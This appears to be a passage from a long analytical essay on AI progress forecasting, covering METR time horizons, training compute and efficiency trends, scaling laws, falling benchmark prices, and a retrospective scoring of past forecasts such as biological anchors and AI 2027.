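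*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. The time horizons inferred from the models' ECI scores, meaning the length of task they could complete 80% of the time, were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Extrapolating to the best models of September 2026 gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend.

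We should expect much of the gap in level if real work is messier than benchmark tasks. Part of it may also come from the 80% threshold, because some real tasks may be impossible, as Naam's critics point out. If 15% of tasks were impossible as stated, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it could do only on much shorter tasks. The critics also question whether the ECI is the right basis for comparison, and suggest that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead.

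The difference in growth matters more, because a constant gap in level would leave the doubling time unchanged. But four months is a short period for measuring growth, since horizons would have doubled only about once in that time at METR's latest rate. Naam's data are good evidence against reading a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do most 27-hour jobs, but only early evidence that real-world growth is slower. They are consistent with METR's result that models remain weaker on tasks that need judgment.

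Errors in the human times affect the level of the time horizons much more than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and estimated times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individuals would have moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

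An error that makes every human time too short by the same factor shortens all the horizons by that factor and leaves their growth rate unchanged, just as changing a power law's prefactor leaves its exponent unchanged. Only an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the available data cannot rule out. Those tasks would then appear shorter than they would be for a typical engineer, and METR would have underestimated both the horizons of recent models and their rate of growth.

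### Faster progress at Anthropic since October 2025

There may have been a second acceleration. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That comparison period begins at about the time of the first acceleration, so the second would be in addition to the first.

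METR thinks AI systems working on AI research probably account for most of the increase. That would be a different kind of cause from the one in 2024, when developers adopted a new way of training and running models. Faster research could speed up progress under any method, and if better models made research faster still, the doubling time would keep falling. The record would then not fit a single break followed by a constant rate.

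So far the public evidence for this is limited. On AECI, a benchmark index for Anthropic's models, the rate of improvement increased about 1.9-fold when METR included unreleased models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate, could explain the results for the public models alone. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reanalyzed METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The finding also covers only one developer, whereas the 2024 acceleration appears in records that cover the whole field.

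## Growth of training compute and of training efficiency

How fast released models improve depends on how quickly developers increase training compute and training efficiency. Training compute has grown quickly since 2020, with some signs of a pause around 2025. Efficiency has also improved quickly, but estimates of the rate differ widely, partly because the compute a new method saves depends on the scale of training and on the older method chosen for comparison.

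### Training compute up to 2026

In 2024, Sevilla and Roldán estimated that the training compute of notable models was growing about 4.1-fold per year. Gundlach and colleagues use this figure to convert between compute and calendar time. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown 5-fold per year since 2020. The 90% confidence interval is 4 to 6, so the two estimates are compatible, although they describe different sets of models. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 800 times as much as Chinchilla's.

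A rate averaged over six years can hide a recent pause. Five years of fivefold annual growth followed by a year with none would still average 3.8-fold a year. There was some sign of a pause in 2025, when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, its model from earlier that year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Capabilities improved faster than before in this period, so a forecast based on pretraining compute would have been too low.

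Future growth may also be harder to sustain. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs had lengthened by 1.4-fold per year, and expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which lengthening them further would make little economic sense. If runs stopped lengthening and other trends continued, compute growth would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold per year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold per year, compared with about 6-fold in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by using a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

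The leading developers are still rapidly increasing the amount of compute they buy. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold per year and OpenAI's 3-fold, and chip performance per dollar is growing about 1.5-fold per year. This spending also covers research and serving users, so its growth doesn't show how fast training runs will grow.

### What a count of training compute includes

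For a model trained only to predict text, the estimate of 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, covers nearly all the compute in the final training run. Reinforcement learning adds compute for generating answers and for learning from them, and developers rarely publish either amount. A total for pretraining alone therefore covers nearly all of GPT-3's training compute, but may leave out a substantial part of a recent model's.

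Even a complete count of one model's training compute omits other compute related to the model. Developers often train a small model on text generated by a larger one, a method called distillation, and the usual count excludes the larger model. It also excludes research experiments and inference, the computation a model does while answering. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) fills part of this gap by estimating how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Growth in a company's compute is becoming a separate trend from growth in compute per model, and scaling laws for pretraining concern only the latter.

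### Estimating efficiency from published models

The best-known estimate of efficiency gains comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose loss was known on one of three standard texts, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They then added a time trend to the two-term scaling law:

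L = E + A/(N e^(pY))^a + B/(D e^(qY))^b

A model trained Y years after a reference date performs as if it had e^(pY) times as many parameters and e^(qY) times as much training data, where p and q are the yearly rates at which each parameter and each training token become more useful. Compute is proportional to the number of parameters N times the number of training tokens D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls at a rate of p + q and halves every ln 2/(p + q) years.

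"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compared about 90 versions of a formula for predicting a language model's loss, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. The chosen version implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or fell 2.8-fold per year. Over ten years, that interval corresponds to an efficiency gain of between 380-fold and 17-million-fold. The estimate excludes improvements made after pretraining.

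Gundlach and colleagues convert the central estimate into a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. At one halving every 8 months, a gain of that size would take just under ten years, and eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold.

The chosen formula lets A and B differ between the three texts but keeps the exponents a and b the same for all models and years, so a new method can only reduce the compute needed by a factor that is the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues knew that recurrent networks and transformers might scale differently, and tried three versions with varying exponents. These predicted left-out models almost as well as the chosen one, so the published results were not enough to determine whether the exponents had changed.

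### Bias from how developers choose their compute

The formula also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that their efficiency differs, and that they choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes the effect of the methods to the data and underestimates progress. If better methods let developers use less data, the fit overestimates progress.

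In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% per year was estimated at 16.5% when data and hidden quality had a correlation of 0.5, and at 93% when the correlation was -0.5. Whitfill suspects an overestimate because the fitted data exponent was only about 0.04, while the Chinchilla experiments gave 0.37. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high.

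The ninefold figure is probably much too large. Reducing the growth rate ninefold would turn a gain of 22,000 into one of about 3, which is less than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM in even the smallest experiments. Part of the gap between the exponents also has a simpler cause, which is that Ho and colleagues usually left out the irreducible loss. This makes the fitted exponent smaller, but it shrinks the yearly improvement in about the same proportion, so the ratio of the two hardly changes. Whitfill presents the figure only as a first pass. The general objection is still valid, but it doesn't apply to experiments, because researchers choose the compute themselves.

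### Why the yearly rate depends on the reference model

Gundlach and colleagues raise a different problem, which would remain even if the data were perfect. When two methods have different exponents, there is no single rate of efficiency progress. To see why, imagine a developer who builds the same kind of sparse transformer every year, with 4.1 times as much compute each time and no other change. Suppose also that sparsity always halves the compute needed, as they assume. Their fitted curves for LSTMs and modern transformers then imply roughly the following gains:

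| Year | Training compute | Gain over a dense transformer | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP | 2 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP | 2 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 2 | 4,300 |

The LSTM column extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The dense transformer has the same exponent as the sparse one here, so the ratio between their compute needs stays at 2. The LSTM's exponent is smaller (0.067, compared with 0.093), so the gain over the LSTM grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 - 1, or 0.39. If compute grows 4.1-fold each year, the gain therefore grows by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or 1.73, each year.

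The rounded exponents give annual efficiency growth of 73%, and Gundlach and colleagues report 63%. Measured against dense transformers, the same models show no efficiency growth. Both results are correct, but a developer who already uses transformers can use only the second to judge whether the methods are getting better. A forecaster who adds the 63% to the growth in compute, as if it came from new ideas, would expect it to continue even if compute stopped growing.

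The rate of exactly zero depends on the assumption that sparsity gives the same gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* objects that the gain from sparse models appears to grow with scale too. The sparse scaling laws fitted by Ludziejewski and colleagues and by Krajewski and colleagues imply that this gain grows by only about 6% and 9% per year, respectively, when compute grows 4.1-fold per year. The rate against dense transformers is then slightly above zero but far below the rate against LSTMs.

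### Accounting for past efficiency gains

Gundlach and colleagues also divided their estimate of a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs among individual changes, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including sparsity | 2.6 | 12% |
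| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two changes together account for 88%, and both save more compute at larger scales.

The Chinchilla correction changed how developers divided training compute between model size and data, but not the architecture or the training algorithm. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute for larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. This division was close to the best at the scale of their experiments, but at larger scales it left models with far too little data. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting it reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but about 7 at 10^23. Developers therefore had little reason to notice the error until their training runs became large.

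If the reconstruction is right, small developers benefited much less from the same discoveries. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over a decade. Forethought used an earlier version of the estimates to calculate the gain if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The total gain would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Most of the remaining gain would have come from the switch to transformers.

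The total of 3,360 could be wrong by about a factor of ten in either direction, and it does not fully explain the record. Gundlach and colleagues describe the remaining gap as 6.5-fold, but the two figures they compare span different periods. Their total reflects eleven years of growth at 2.1-fold per year, while the 22,000 corresponds to less than ten years. Over the same eleven years, the gap is closer to 28-fold. Better data and tokenisers, which they left out of the total, could account for some of it.

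### Better data as a source of efficiency

Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) and accepted much of this criticism of his own earlier estimate. His best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The estimates he reviewed, which mostly cover pretraining, have central values between 3-fold and about 20-fold per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its higher figure by subjectively weighting the trends at different capability levels, although Ho gives the median from the same author's work as 16-fold.

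GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training efficiency grew 10-fold per year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but Ho finds their designs too similar for architecture alone to explain such a difference. He thinks better data explains much of it, citing Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Distillation can make the gain look larger than it is, because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model being distilled.

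Epoch AI also points to a weakness in the explanation that methods become more valuable with scale. Capabilities kept improving in the year before the review without much growth in training compute. Such methods cannot explain an improvement at constant scale, but better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is the best direct comparison of data with methods. Patel and Han chose an openly published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They could not compare losses because the training texts differed, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the GPT-2 recipe to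 that of OLMo 2, an open model, cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

Multiplying the two gains gives a 44-fold improvement, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of only 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain. Both recipes use transformers, so the comparison excludes the switch to transformers, the largest source of gains in the longer record.

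The balance between data and methods may well differ at the frontier. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully selected text because they can store little, while large ones can also learn from lower-quality text. They add that many changes to methods were valuable because they kept large training runs stable, a benefit that does not appear in savings measured at small scale. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of data filtering shrank with scale and eventually disappeared. Data could therefore explain most of the gain at 10^19 FLOP and a smaller share at 10^25.

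Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that core learning methods have improved less than 10-fold since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the tuning it needed. Byrnes separately counts longer context windows, better use of hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that add abilities and are hard to express as a saving in compute. Separating them helps to avoid counting some gains twice. For example, a company that buys more chips may find that it can use only 40% of their peak speed instead of 60%. If its engineers restore the 60%, they increase useful compute by half. But a forecaster who already assumed 60% when estimating the company's compute would count this gain twice by also adding it as a gain in efficiency.

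As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from better use of hardware and 8-fold from data. Only the total is measured, and many other divisions would fit it. Even at this small scale, efficiency improved about 100-fold after allowing for cheaper hardware, or roughly 1.9-fold per year.

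### What reasoning was worth in pretraining compute

These estimates largely leave out reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Ho and Berg (2025), expresses the effect of this training as a compute-equivalent gain. They fitted a sigmoid relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for OpenAI's models without reasoning training. By this fit, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

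Early reasoning models showed gains of around 10-fold across three science and mathematics benchmarks, although reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to their training compute. Results for Claude models were similar, with gains ranging from none to 100-fold. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and they attribute roughly equal factors to reasoning training and to longer answers, or about 3 each if the total gain is 10-fold. Extended thinking made answers 10 to 20 times longer, which offset part of the saving in training by making answers more expensive for users.

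The figure is a rough estimate of a one-time jump on particular benchmarks, not a yearly rate. The two Claude models may have differed in more than reasoning, and allowing the models more tokens usually raised the estimate. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed almost no improvement. Epoch AI also notes that its method ignores other improvements in pretraining among the older models, so it may underestimate the gain from reasoning. A forecaster could apply a factor of 10 to competition mathematics, but not to every task.

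### The falling price of a benchmark score

Prices are another measure of efficiency, and they reflect the compute spent on answers. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025, and that this fell to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

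How fast the price of reaching a given score falls depends on the task and on how long models have been able to reach that score. The price fell 16- to 19-fold per year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games and puzzles. It falls at a rate of 75-fold per year when models first reach a score, but at 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge more for a new ability, until competitors catch up. This may be one reason an earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year.

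Cheaper chips, competition and small models distilled from large ones also lower prices, so a 13-fold fall in price does not mean that training became 13 times more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold per year for frontier models. According to Byrnes, the paper estimated efficiency progress at about 3-fold after adjusting for hardware prices and using open models to reduce the effect of competition. Byrnes attributes most of that progress to distillation, so the estimate mainly reflects the efficiency of running models rather than of training them.

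Most users also don't keep buying last year's performance at the lowest price. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that posted prices adjusted for quality fell by about half per year in 2025 and 2026, while the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The estimated rate of decline is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks used to adjust for quality. Leaving out those whose questions may have appeared in training data changed it by 0.49 log points per year, compared with a main estimate of 0.73, even though the ranking of models barely changed.

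### Legal thresholds stated in training compute

Some laws use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. The EU AI Act's threshold for "systemic risk" is 10^25 FLOP, as Tech Jacks Solutions notes. A fixed threshold identifies the same level of capability only if the relation between compute and capability doesn't change. If efficiency improves 3-fold per year, developers can match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. If it improves 10-fold per year, they need only 10^22 FLOP. Reasoning training and longer answers can also make a model more capable while adding little or nothing to its training compute.

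Past efficiency gains depended on scale, which weakens this objection somewhat. Forethought discusses a proposal to cap all training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its supporters also want to restrict research because they expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall 3-fold per year. If much of that fall came from using the same methods at larger scale, it would slow down under a cap, and the cap would remain effective for longer. At the 13-month doubling time that Forethought calculated for constant compute, efficiency would rise about 7-fold in three years instead of 27-fold. But that calculation covers only pretraining, and nobody has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning would change if training compute stopped growing.

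## Forecasts written before the outcome was known

Anyone who fits a curve to past results already knows those results when choosing the curve's shape, the year it starts and the models to leave out. Epoch AI, for instance, separated reasoning models from the rest only after reasoning models had succeeded. A forecaster who writes down a number in advance has to make such choices without knowing the outcome. The forecast could easily fail, so its success is better evidence for the regularity behind it than a close fit to past results.

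How much a forecast tests depends on what the forecaster already knows. Someone who knows the training compute and predicts only the result tests a scaling law almost in isolation. A forecast for a calendar date also depends on how much compute developers will buy and which methods they will invent.

### GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes the best-known success. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured their loss on internal code kept out of the training data and fitted a power law with a floor. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this curve to predict the model's final loss, without any partial results from that run. The final loss fell on the curve. OpenAI published the match only as a chart, on which both values lie between 1 and 2 bits per word.

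Extrapolating this far left plenty of room for error. If the reducible loss fell as C^-0.18, as the refitted Chinchilla formula implies for ordinary text, ten thousand times the compute would reduce it to 19% of its starting value. A forecast of no change would therefore have been badly wrong. The same forecast would have missed the final result of Khatri and colleagues' 100,000 GPU-hour reinforcement learning run by only 1.4 percentage points.

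OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It assumed that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate falls as a power of compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. Another test was to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well.

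The method did not change between the small runs and the large one, and OpenAI controlled the compute. OpenAI also published its loss prediction only after the large run, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made other predictions that failed.

### Biological anchors

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on when someone could afford to train transformative AI, or AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She roughly estimated the necessary compute from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain does while growing up, and combined this estimate with trends in hardware prices, spending and training efficiency. Her median forecast was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. In August 2022 she revised the median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030.

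Those dates are still ahead, but we can check one of the assumptions. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given performance would halve every two to three years. Halving every 2.5 years would improve efficiency about 5-fold in six years. The eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 would improve it about 500-fold. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, efficiency improved only about 15-fold from 2019 to 2025, including gains from better data. Cotra's assumed rate was too slow by either estimate, but the six-year improvement it implies could be too low by a factor of 3 or of 100.

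Sparse models became common after she published, and developers later added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The framework can represent sparse models fairly well as faster efficiency gains. Long reasoning fits less easily, because the framework estimated only the compute needed to train one sufficiently capable model.

### The first year of reasoning models

Around the end of 2024, a few months after o1, a survey by the AI Digest asked for forecasts of AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 forecasters with the results:

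| Benchmark | Best score at the time, including o3 | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

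OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so some people saw lower starting scores than others when they answered. The median forecasts were still good, with errors in both directions. Some forecasters who explained their answers expected reasoning models to do especially well on software bugs, but progress there was slower than they expected. Many who were too pessimistic about Cybench had not extended the existing trend at all. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

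ryan_greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress in 2025. Developers were greatly increasing reinforcement learning compute, and if large training runs also went well, models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 137 minutes, almost two doublings short. Greenblatt had treated eight hours as plausible rather than most likely, so this was a mild failure. But he had reasoned from the growth of an input, reinforcement learning compute, when nobody had yet published a good curve for what it buys.

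In his August 2025 review, he noted that a single jump at o3, followed by growth near the old rate, could explain that year's faster doubling. He forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years and lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. In 2026, he raised the probability to just under 30% by the end of 2028 in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

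### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. No company had clearly done a larger training run than GPT-4.5's.

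Although the predictions were written down beforehand, their score depends on choices made afterwards. The project's published graph contained an error. Time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the project's model implied. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the overall score from 65% to 75%, because 7 of the 15 predictions concern compute.

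The project then used the 65% figure to adjust its dates, moving the rise to superintelligence from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. This is reasonable if the scenario was wrong only about speed, but its parts have since progressed at different speeds. In a central version of its forecasting model, AI systems would complete 120-hour tasks, or about three working weeks of work, 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR's November horizon of up to 27 hours is for 50% success, and the 80% horizon may be only a fifth of that. Compared with the data Naam collected from inside OpenAI and Google, the scenario's horizons were more than 100 times too long.

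*AI 2027* forecast that AI would make progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February, the project judged that this speedup was behind schedule. By November, Mowshowitz considered METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate covers capabilities as a whole at one company, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the forecast.

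### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She explained in March that she had started from the 2019 to 2025 trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and had gone higher because recent doublings might have been faster.

Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, her median implies a doubling time of about 173 days, almost the same as Greenblatt's 170. A doubling time of 131 days, METR's estimate that month for models since 2023, would have given about 40 hours. Her range therefore included the faster trend, but she gave the older one more weight.

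Seven weeks later she thought 24 hours was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's suite had 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours on tasks of this kind at the end of the year, though she doubted that METR would be able to measure it.

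METR's November result of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's January forecast and far below her March one, but it comes from newer and harder tasks. We can convert it crudely to the old suite. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months, which means tenfold growth in a year and would put the best models of November 2025 at about 2.7 hours on the new tasks. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.8 hours on the old ones. If the new tasks shorten horizons by that ratio, 27 hours corresponds to about 48 on the old suite, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile in January and about half her guess in March.

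This conversion could easily be off by a factor of two or more, because the horizon of Opus 4.5 is so uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times barely affect the growth rates, so the rates are easier to compare than the levels. By that comparison, the growth forecast in January was too slow, although changing the tasks can also shift the rate, as it did in METR's revision that month.

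### The slowdown that has not appeared

Early in 2026 the LessWrong essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast doubling would not last. Its reason, similar to Ord's, was that developers could multiply reinforcement learning compute quickly only while it was a small share of the total. Its best guess was that growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return fully to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Two years of faster growth would still have left horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied.

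METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no such slowdown. But the estimate is fitted to many models and responds slowly to the last few, so it might not show a very recent slowdown. The outcome of the forecast for 2027 is not yet known.

The argument about compute may also be correct for a fixed training recipe, but developers keep changing their recipes, and AI systems have begun to speed up the research. The essay predicted that AI would double the speed of companies' research only when time horizons reached about six months. The roughly twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic came when the best public models had horizons of about a day, though Anthropic's unreleased models may be stronger.

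Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the rate of capability growth. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If software normally supplies between half and two thirds of the growth, doubling the total rate with no extra growth in compute requires software progress to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up software progress 2- to 3-fold, the wider range she adopts, requires the square of that increase in labour, or 4 to 9 times as much. She raises this to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find. If the effect compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This forecast is now on record too, and it extrapolates from a change seen for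 one year at one company.

### Rate, form and missing variables

| Forecast | Change of method before the outcome | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | None | None |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Sparse models, reinforcement learning, long reasoning | Rate of efficiency gains too slow; longer reasoning missing |
| Eight-hour horizon by August 2025 | None, but reinforcement learning was growing quickly | Rate too fast |
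| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | None | Rate too fast on most measures |
| Doubling every 170 days; 24 hours by end of 2026 | None, but AI was taking over more of the research | Rate too slow |
| Return to slower doubling | The same | Probably missing variables |

An error in the assumed growth rate makes a forecast less accurate over time. If a forecast assumes that horizons double every 173 days and they actually double every 110, it is too low by a factor of 2.3 after one year and 5.3 after two. But this is the easiest error to correct. Cotra corrected hers within two months of her forecast, when a single new model made the old rate implausible.

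Extending the falling scores on the test about bets would have been the clearest case of choosing the wrong type of curve. The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* is harder to judge. It fitted the 2025 time horizons well, but a plain exponential with a shorter doubling time would also have fitted them well.

If AI is speeding up its own development, a forecast that left this out would at first seem to have only the wrong growth rate. Later it would seem to have the wrong functional form, because the doubling time would keep shrinking. Re-estimating the rate would help for a while, but the forecast would fall behind again until it included AI's contribution to research as a variable.

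### What so few forecasts can support

These forecasts are few, and people mostly remember them because they succeeded or failed conspicuously. The forecasters are also not independent of one another. Cotra now works at METR, and Greenblatt helped with the modelling in her November essay. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls preparing an explanation of why experts had come to expect human-level AI later, but opinion reversed before he published it.

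Three forecasts made between August 2025 and early 2026 now look too slow: Greenblatt's 170 days, Cotra's 24 hours and the predicted slowdown. Even if they were independent and each had a 50% chance of being too slow, all three would be too slow one time in eight. They also relied on the same METR chart, so they are closer to one error than to three. That is not enough reason to speed up every extrapolation, especially as several forecasts for 2025 were too fast.

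The GPT-4 result shows that a scaling law can hold over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute when the method stays the same. No comparable forecast of loss at a stated amount of compute spans any of the three changes of method. The forecasts for calendar dates cannot fill that gap because they depend on guesses about spending and research as well as on the regularity. The 2025 survey is less prone to selection bias because it fixed its questions in advance and reported all the answers, but it covers only five benchmarks and one year.

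## How long re-measurement took and what it cost

The re-measurement lag is the time from a new method's publication to the first published scaling law fitted to it, or to a corrected scaling law. It ranged from one to seven years across the three changes of method.

| Change | New method | First scaling law | Main correction | Lag in months | Cost of the studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks to transformers | Vaswani and colleagues, June 2017 | Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | Hoffmann and colleagues, March 2022 | 31 to the law, 57 to the correction | Models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, then over 400 models |
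| Dense to sparse models | Shazeer and colleagues, January 2017 | Clark and colleagues, February 2022 | Krajewski and colleagues, February 2024 | 61 to the law, 85 to the correction | 168 models, then over 100 runs |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | Tan and colleagues, September 2025; Khatri and colleagues, October 2025 | None agreed so far | 12 and 13 to the laws | 63 models; over 400,000 GPU-hours |

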